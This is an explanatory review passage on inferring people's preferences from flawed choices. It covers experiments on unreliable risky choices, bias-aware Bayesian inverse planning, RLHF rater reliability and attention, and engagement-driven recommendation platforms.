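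The assumption about consistent people can also fail, because someone may make the same error in every frame. An employee who wrongly thinks the pension plan charges a fee will decline the plan under either default, and Goldin and Reck's method will record a preference against pensions. To catch errors like this, the observer needs a way to test the choice itself.

### Three tests for an unreliable choice

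In 2026 Bernheim and three other economists compared three such tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a helper with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and unlimited ability to calculate would choose differently. The category includes more than mistakes. Someone who only glances at two phone contracts, to save effort they value at $5, may be acting sensibly, yet a helper who can calculate without effort could improve on the result.

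Bernheim and colleagues say a person can choose badly in three ways: by misunderstanding the options, pursuing the wrong aims, or failing to find the best option for their aims. They doubt that evidence could ever show that someone's aims are wrong. If someone knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact will prove them wrong. The tests are therefore designed to detect only the other two kinds of failure. A test may still be useful if it misses many bad choices, because an observer can combine it with others, but flagging good choices throws away evidence.

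In the main experiment, 999 people recruited online each made 20 choices, on average half of them risky. In a basic risky task, a person chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. In other tasks, the experimenters divided the probabilities of both prizes by five. The sure sum was equally often $1 above and $1 below the gamble's average value, so someone who cared only about averages would take the safer option half the time. People took the sure sum about three quarters of the time, which shows caution over small stakes. They took the safer option about 15 percentage points less often when neither option was certain, which is the common-ratio effect. Bernheim and colleagues asked whether these patterns would count as errors under each test.

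Some participants had to fill in a table before each choice, giving the chance and the payment for each colour of ticket in a bag. They got 11% of the tables for risky tasks wrong. They took the sure sum 75% of the time when the table was right and 67% when it was wrong. The common-ratio effect was 15 percentage points when the table was right and 8 when it was wrong. Discarding the choices that people misunderstood therefore slightly strengthens both the tendency to take the sure sum and the common-ratio effect.

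This test is reliable for the errors it catches, but it misses many others. Bernheim and colleagues measured how many using tasks without risk, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount and people only had to work out which bag paid more. In about a quarter of the wrong choices, the person had filled in the table correctly. Many of these people seem to have distrusted their own arithmetic and avoided the option that required it. Such failures can happen more easily when choices involve risk. When people chose twice between the same gamble and a sure sum, once with the sum above the gamble's average value and once with it below, 6% rejected the higher sum but accepted the lower one. Only a quarter of those pairs had an error in the tables.

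Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. They took the safer option in 43% of the choices they rated below 50, compared with 78% of the others. The common-ratio effect was 19 points in the more confident choices but reversed, to −15 points, in the less confident ones. An observer who discards low-confidence choices would conclude that people really prefer the safer option and that their riskier choices are errors.

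**Matching patterns.** The third test, which underlies Oprea's mirrors, checks whether a pattern in risky choices also appears in a task with a right answer, where it must be an error. If it does, the observer infers that it is an error in the risky task too. The patterns matched among people who filled in tables only after they had finished choosing. In the tasks without risk, they took the sum that needed no calculation 64% of the time, and this share fell by 14 percentage points in the tasks that corresponded to the scaled-down gambles. By this test, caution and the common-ratio effect are errors, whereas the confidence ratings imply the opposite.

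### What low confidence and matching patterns measure

To find out what people meant by low confidence, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to explain theirs. After making ten choices, participants learned eight possible reasons for low confidence through examples about a man deciding between two social events. They then rated how well each reason fitted the choices they had felt least sure of. Four reasons implied that the person suspected an error, such as misunderstanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut. The other four implied no suspected error, such as finding the options almost equally good or thinking there was more than one right way to weigh them.

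For risky choices, the top-rated reason implied a suspected error only 22% of the time, and a reason that didn't imply one came top 87% of the time. (The figures add up to more than 100% because of ties.) In half of the cases, the top reason was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes an even chance of $30 over a sure $14 may be certain that this is the right choice for them and still not feel confident, because they may win nothing. This also explains why people were more confident when they took the sure sum.

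In the tasks without risk, 52% of the top reasons implied a suspected error, so the same question measures different things in different tasks. Asking people more precisely how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and information, raised that share for risky choices only to 38%.

People's explanations of their choices can be false, as the experiments on choice blindness showed. Some answers here also look confused, since a fair number of people who had taken the sure sum said that their chosen option was risky. But doubting the explanations doesn't make the test valid, because a lack of confidence can't be treated as a sign of error if nobody can tell why the person lacks it.

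A different weakness of pattern matching is that the tasks without risk have to resemble the risky ones, so people may mistake them for lotteries and apply their ordinary attitude to risk. The table shows the results when experimenters separate confused participants from the rest. The last two rows come from an experiment with 1,200 people that used Oprea's format, in which the options look the same in both kinds of task and a quiz comes first. A person who always took the larger average would score 50% and 0 points.

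| Group | Lotteries: safer option | Lotteries: common-ratio effect | No risk: "safer" option | No risk: "common-ratio effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all the choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Of these, task mistaken for a lottery | – | – | 71% | 23 points |
| Of these, task recognised as riskless | – | – | 53% | 4 points |
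| Oprea's format, errors in the quiz | 75% | 10 points | 58% | 4 points |
| Oprea's format, no errors in the quiz | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

The patterns in the lotteries hardly depend on confusion, but in the tasks without risk they are strong among people who thought they faced a lottery and almost absent among people who didn't. A red box reminding people that a task involved no risk similarly weakened the patterns.

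If errors in the quiz mostly reflected low effort, as Oprea argued, people who made no errors should also show weaker patterns in the lotteries. Their patterns were slightly stronger here, although they were somewhat weaker in Oprea's own data. Correcting people's answers doesn't seem to clear up their misunderstandings. In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, people who had needed corrections during the instructions were still much more likely to misread the later tasks.

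A small part of the match remains among people who knew that there was no risk. One cause seems to be doubt about their own calculations. In another experiment, when the second of two options paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first needed a calculation, and 84% of the time if only the second did. Their arithmetic was usually right, and their errors were not biased upward or downward. People who dislike uncertainty may avoid an amount they might have miscalculated, just as they avoid a lottery, and such avoidance is no reason to call their choices between lotteries errors. People also reported approaching the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment with the red box, 82% said they had calculated in the tasks without risk, but only 48% said so for the lotteries.

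These results remove an argument for treating caution and the common-ratio effect as errors, but they don't show that the choices are sound. Both patterns remain when the observer discards misunderstood or low-confidence choices. However, the test for misunderstanding missed a quarter of the errors in an easier task, and people often have low confidence for reasons other than suspecting an error. An observer has good grounds to discard a choice when the person misunderstood the options, but can't yet use either of the broader tests to decide which of the remaining choices to discard.

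### Whether anything coherent remains

Each of these filters would be easier to justify if a person's choices became coherent once the errors were removed. In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that nobody has shown that they do. In their view, behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, although psychology provides no evidence of such an agent. In this picture, the shell causes lapses of attention, memory and self-control, and "purifying" someone's preferences means working out what the agent inside would have chosen.

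"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a cafeteria customer with unlimited powers of attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. This person may still feel like having cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Their preference depends on the frame even though they have made no error of fact or reasoning, because reasoning can't determine which of the two a person should fancy.

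The objection is serious for Goldin and Reck, who assume that even the customers who follow the default have their own preference about sharing data. If those customers have no preference, there is no true figure between 40% and 65% to discover. Cerigioni likewise gives the conscious process a fixed ranking, although he says the method could work with other kinds of conscious behaviour. The objection is less serious for Bernheim and Rangel, who define "better" by what people choose, without claiming that the choices express a deeper aim, and who leave the cake and the fruit unranked. But once they discard a choice because the person was confused or manipulated, they too need an account of what counts as an error.

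The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that correcting preferences doesn't require assuming that people have an inner rational agent. An economist can ask what a person would prefer without a particular false belief or lapse of attention, and treat the answer as better evidence of what is good for them. This hypothetical claim doesn't require a complete and consistent set of preferences to exist already in the person's mind.

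Hausman's reply works well for errors an observer can name. A person who mistakes a riskless bag for a lottery will choose differently once they understand it, and we can say so without any theory of what is inside them. The reply doesn't help with the cafeteria, where the choice still depends on the display after every error has been corrected. An observer can find out which kind of case they face by correcting one error at a time and checking whether the person's choices in different frames converge. If the choices still differ when no known error is left, the observer has no reason to expect more data to show how the person ranks the two options, and leaving them unranked may be the most accurate description of what the person wants.

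## Inferring utility with a model of the chooser's errors

An observer can keep every choice and model how choices go wrong, instead of discarding the unreliable ones. This preserves information that filtering would lose. For example, the latte drinker's habitual order is poor evidence of what they want today, but an observer who knows how habits form can treat it as good evidence of what the drinker used to enjoy.

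Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, provides the method. Let u be a utility function, b a bias and c the choices the observer has seen. Then

P(u, b | c) ∝ P(c | u, b) × P(u) × P(b).

P(u) and P(b) are the probabilities the observer gave to the goals and the bias before seeing the choices. P(c | u, b) is the chance that someone with those goals and that bias would make these choices. The sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To learn about the goals alone, the observer adds up the probabilities for each u across all the biases. Mindermann and Armstrong call b the planner. Behaviour alone fits any goals, so the observer must also rely on the list of possible biases to infer them.

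### Leaving out a bias

Consider again the present-biased person with β = 0.8 and δ = 1, who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Suppose the observer assumes that everyone discounts at a constant rate, multiplying the value of money by d for each day of delay. The choice then means

100 > 110d, and therefore d < 0.91.

Over 30 days these daily factors multiply to less than 0.058. The observer calculates that $1,700 in 30 days is worth at most $97 to this person now, and predicts that they would rather have $100 today. The person actually values the $1,700 at 0.8 × 1,700 = $1,360, and would wait 30 days for anything above $125 rather than take $100 today.

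More questions of the same kind make the prediction worse. If the observer keeps raising tomorrow's payment, the person becomes indifferent at $125, which gives d = 0.8. The observer then predicts that the person would turn down $80,000 in 30 days.

An observer who allows for present bias can correct this with one well-chosen question. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the person discounts at a constant d = 0.9 or has β = 0.8 and δ = 1, and that either kind of person picks what they prefer 90% of the time. Both kinds are equally likely to take $100 today, so that choice leaves the odds even. If the person then chooses $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, the odds of present bias rise to 9 to 1, because a present-biased person would choose this 90% of the time and a constant discounter only 10%. If the observer had initially given present bias a probability of zero, no choice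 could have raised it, and the observer would have had to dismiss the second answer as a slip.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, extended this method to people who may also have false beliefs. They simulated someone walking through a grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant gives the walker some utility on arrival and a further amount, which may be negative, one step later. The walker divides any utility d steps away by 1 + kd, so its value falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

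Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and a vegetarian café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. The café is five steps away, and the route to it passes the doughnut shop after three steps. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 and the café 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.48, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the café only 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67, so the walker goes in. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this change, but a "sophisticated" walker does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

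Evans and colleagues wrote a program that calculates how probable each combination of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants are open, strength of discounting, type of walker and amount of random error is, given the route. When the walker passes one branch of the doughnut shop, heads for the café and ends up in another branch, two explanations remain likely: the walker chooses very erratically, or is naive and moderately prefers the café. A naive walker with a much stronger preference would have resisted the doughnuts, and one with no preference would have stopped at the nearer branch. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, a sophisticated walker's detour could also mean that they wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

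Evans and colleagues checked these inferences by asking people to make them too. In one test, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence for the program, because the first is a degree of confidence and the second is a share of respondents. With a margin of error of 7 points, the respondents may also have been evenly split. Better support comes from a test in which people explained a route in their own words. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest.

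Agreement with bystanders shows that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but people can misread each other. The program also assumes that a walker prefers whichever option has the higher utility before discounting. Someone who thinks that a pleasure counts for more when it is close would say instead that the walker preferred the doughnut.

### Learning the biases from data

A list of biases helps only if it includes the one the person has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, instead tried to learn the planner by training a neural network to turn a map and a reward function into moves. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, and that the observer either knows the person's goals in some tasks or can count on the person to plan nearly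 optimally.

When the observer knows the person's goals on some tasks, the network first learns to imitate the person on those tasks. The observer then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour on the other tasks. When the observer knows none of the goals, the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and the observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The inferred rewards were almost useless when the network did not first learn to imitate the optimal planner.

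Shah and colleagues tested both methods on six kinds of simulated person: one optimal, two present-biased, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident about where each step would lead. Each kind had two versions, one that always took the option it rated highest and one that followed the logit choice rule. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that an assistant would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, averaged over the six kinds.

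| Observer's model of the person | People without random error | People with random error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, network planner | 87% | 47% |
| Logit choice rule, network planner | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned, no goals known | 87% | 86% |
| Optimal, exact planner | 96% | 48% |

The exact planner calculates the best route instead of approximating it with a network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning someone's biases was much smaller than the loss from using an imprecise network. The left-hand column supports this, since even wrongly assuming optimality worked better with an exact planner than the learned planners did. But when people also made random errors, that assumption failed badly and the learned planners did well. An exact planner that allowed for random error might have done better than all of them, but Shah and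 colleagues didn't test one.

### Useful biases and harmful models

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. Someone who goes to the Thai restaurant every night reveals nothing about how they rank the other restaurants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that optimal behaviour often hides preferences in this way. In their example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in lane whether they care a lot or a little about speed. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake if they care about speed and otherwise stays put. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore learn how much they care about speed.

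Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. The observer learned more about the person's goals from seven of them, at the right strength, than from optimal behaviour. The exception was a distortion of gains and losses modelled on prospect theory. Excessive optimism was the most informative.

In these simulations the observer knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. When the observer instead treated a biased person as merely noisy, the inferred goals could be worse than no inference at all. In the discounting example, the observer would probably have guessed before seeing any choices that the person would wait a month for $1,700, but became confident of the opposite by misreading the choices. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who assumed the right kind of bias, but only roughly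 the right strength, still did better than one who assumed noise.

The inference can fail even when the model is only slightly wrong. In 2023, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that it is possible to construct tiny biases that make the inferred goals arbitrarily wrong. They also identified conditions under which the error in the goals grows only in proportion to the error in the model. In papers from 2023 and 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors matter. Using the wrong β in the logit rule is harmless because it only rescales the utilities, but using the wrong discount rate is not, and they concluded that mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals. The observer in the discounting example fitted the first choice perfectly but was still wrong by a factor of 14 about how much the person would need in return for waiting a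 month.

These papers assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relaxed this assumption by modelling a person whose reward function is fixed but who is still learning to act well on it. Much of the other recent work concerns the people who help train AI systems.

### Raters whose reliability varies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, raters compare two answers to the same question. Developers then fit a reward function R to the comparisons, using the logit choice rule:

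P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)])).

They train the model to give answers with a high reward. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison, which amounts to assuming that all judgements are equally reliable. Earlier researchers varied it with the rater's expertise, the kind of feedback or the difficulty of the question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it with the choice itself. They ask another language model to estimate the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

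β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls.

With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05. Suppose three raters pick an answer that commits a fallacy, with D = 0.8, and one picks the sound answer, with D = 0.2. At the start of training, when both answers have the same reward, each choice changes the rewards in proportion to its β. The three raters' choices have a combined weight of 0.14 and the fourth rater's has a weight of 0.95, so training favors the sound answer. With a constant β, it would favor the fallacious answer by three to one.

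Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to elicit 29 cognitive biases, with simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with the varying β, and about 1.7% after training with a constant β. The last figure is expected, since most of the labels rewarded the biased answer. When the raters were split evenly, the model gave the unbiased answer 82.7% of the time with a varying β and 47.9% with a constant one.

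The method depends on how well the language model detects the biases. Compared with training on a constant β, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for biases the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the detector's classifications where it was systematically wrong, so the method needs some correct labels from an outside source.

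Every question in these tests had a better answer that the experimenters could identify, but many questions about preferences have no such answer. If raters compared advice about the Allais problem, the detector would have to classify choosing A and D as biased or unbiased, and its classification could outweigh the judgment of raters who had considered Savage's table and kept their choices. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long shown people to be less rational. For violations of independence, the evidence from people who reconsider their choices is too mixed to support that reply.

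### Differences that raters don't notice

A rater can also choose badly because the important difference is hard to see, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds on the theory of costly attention, from which Matějka and McKay derived the logit rule, and writes the log of the odds of choosing A over B as

η + β[R(A) − R(B)].

Here β measures how much attention the rater gives to this comparison, and η covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. If 60% of raters choose A and η is zero, the log odds are about 0.4. A may be only slightly better, with a difference of 0.4 and raters paying full attention (β = 1), or it may be far better, with a difference of 4 that raters barely notice (β = 0.1). Both cases produce the same split between raters, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help distinguish them.

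Ignoring attention can even put answers in the wrong order. Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and 100 raters compare each pair. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, because its advantages are subtle. B beats C by 88 to 12, because C's flaws are obvious next to B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but when every pair has the same number of comparisons, the standard method ranks answers by their total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so the fitted reward function ranks B first.

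Varying attention makes the log odds inconsistent. If a single reward function explained the choices, the log odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to those for A over C, but here 0.4 + 2.0 is far from 0.4. Xing looked for such discrepancies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and uneven attention isn't the only possible cause, since the votes combine many people and many kinds of question.

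The observer needs evidence beyond the choices to separate close calls from hidden differences. Xing suggests using response times. In an older experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Their response times gave some information about the size of the difference, while their individual choices gave almost none. But nothing in that task hid the large differences. A rater who overlooks a subtle error may choose quickly and confidently, and then response times would mislead the observer too.

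Another remedy is to tell people what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by demonstration. The teacher keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. An earlier method by Merker and colleagues detects neglected features like this from the demonstrations. The robot then keeps what it has inferred about the laptop, discards what it has inferred about the person, and asks the teacher to choose between pairs of movements that differ mainly in their distance from the person. It also tells the teacher which feature to focus on, and it interprets the answers on the assumption that the teacher ignored everything else.

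In simulations, discarding the misleading inferences improved the results by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding and explanations each helped, and they helped more together. But Merker and colleagues had told these participants which goals to teach, so the study shows that the robot could recover an assigned goal, not that it could discover what somebody wanted. In some simulations, explanations helped at first and then made the results worse, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. If people have no settled view, directing their attention might also create a preference, as listing reasons seems to have done for the students who chose posters.

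### What raters expect of the system

Raters may also disagree with each other, or with the developers, because they expect different things of the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road 5, and a crash −100. A rater who thinks the car has a 1% chance of crashing on the cliff road values that road at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and prefers it. If the real chance is 10%, the cliff road is worth −1, and the rater has taught the car to take a road the rater would not have chosen knowing the real risk.

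Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the usual reward in the logit rule with the value each action would have if the system then behaved as the rater expects. They prove, for a simplified case, that if the rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for each step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times the error, so the guarantee is loose. In simulations with four levels of clumsiness, the system did best at three levels when the rater judged its clumsiness correctly, and at the fourth when the rater thought it was perfect.

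To test whether real raters think this way, they showed some participants a video of a car driving well and others a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Confidence depends on more than accuracy, as Bernheim and colleagues found with lotteries, so this restriction may have changed the result. If the effect is real, an observer who ignores what raters expect the car to do will mistake their doubts about it for a dislike of speed.

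### A platform that mistakes impulse for value

Online platforms infer preferences on a far larger scale, mostly from what people click on and how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right response.

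In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the user's reflective side, and the time it takes is worth W. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to continue, and the user then views the next one whether or not they want it. The user therefore views 1/(1 − q) items that they want, on average, followed by p/(1 − p) that they don't. The net benefit of a visit is

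(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The reflective side decides whether to visit, and stays away if this figure is negative. The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Chance of still wanting more (q) | Chance of an impulse (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (the user stays away) | −4 if they visited |
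| 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

A platform that starts in the top row and makes its content more tempting sees visits grow from six items to nine. It therefore makes the content still more tempting, and the user suddenly quits. If it had made the content more worthwhile instead, visits would also have reached nine items, but the user would have gained seven times as much from each one. Even a platform that sincerely wants to please its users can't tell these two changes apart from the length of a visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect at least a little other information about how users value different kinds of content. Design also matters, since a forced break gives the user's reflective side a chance to stop.

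The model defines what the user really wants as what the reflective side wants, so it provides no evidence that this side deserves priority. Researchers have tested the weaker claim that engagement and considered opinion differ. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users about posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had selected for them and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts hostile to political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it had chosen.

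Amanda Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms in 2023. One ranks friends' posts, which people react to quickly, and the other suggests new friends, whom people choose with more care. The post-ranking algorithm showed people fewer posts by friends from other ethnic or religious groups, but the researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. This fits the idea that an algorithm trained on implicit choices learns prejudices that people wouldn't endorse, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

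Poruz Khambatta and colleagues, also in 2023, tested the alternative directly in an experiment. They gave 6,488 people recommendations based either on what those people tended to choose or on what they said they would ideally choose. People clicked somewhat less on the recommendations based on their ideals, but felt they had spent their time better and were willing to pay more for the service.

Stated preferences also have faults. Milli and colleagues calculated that ranking posts by what users said they wanted would reduce hostility but might show people more posts that agreed with their views. Some people may also tell researchers what they think they should enjoy. A better test would let people choose how a platform ranks its content and change the setting whenever they liked, because a person who keeps a setting for months has stated a preference and experienced its results.
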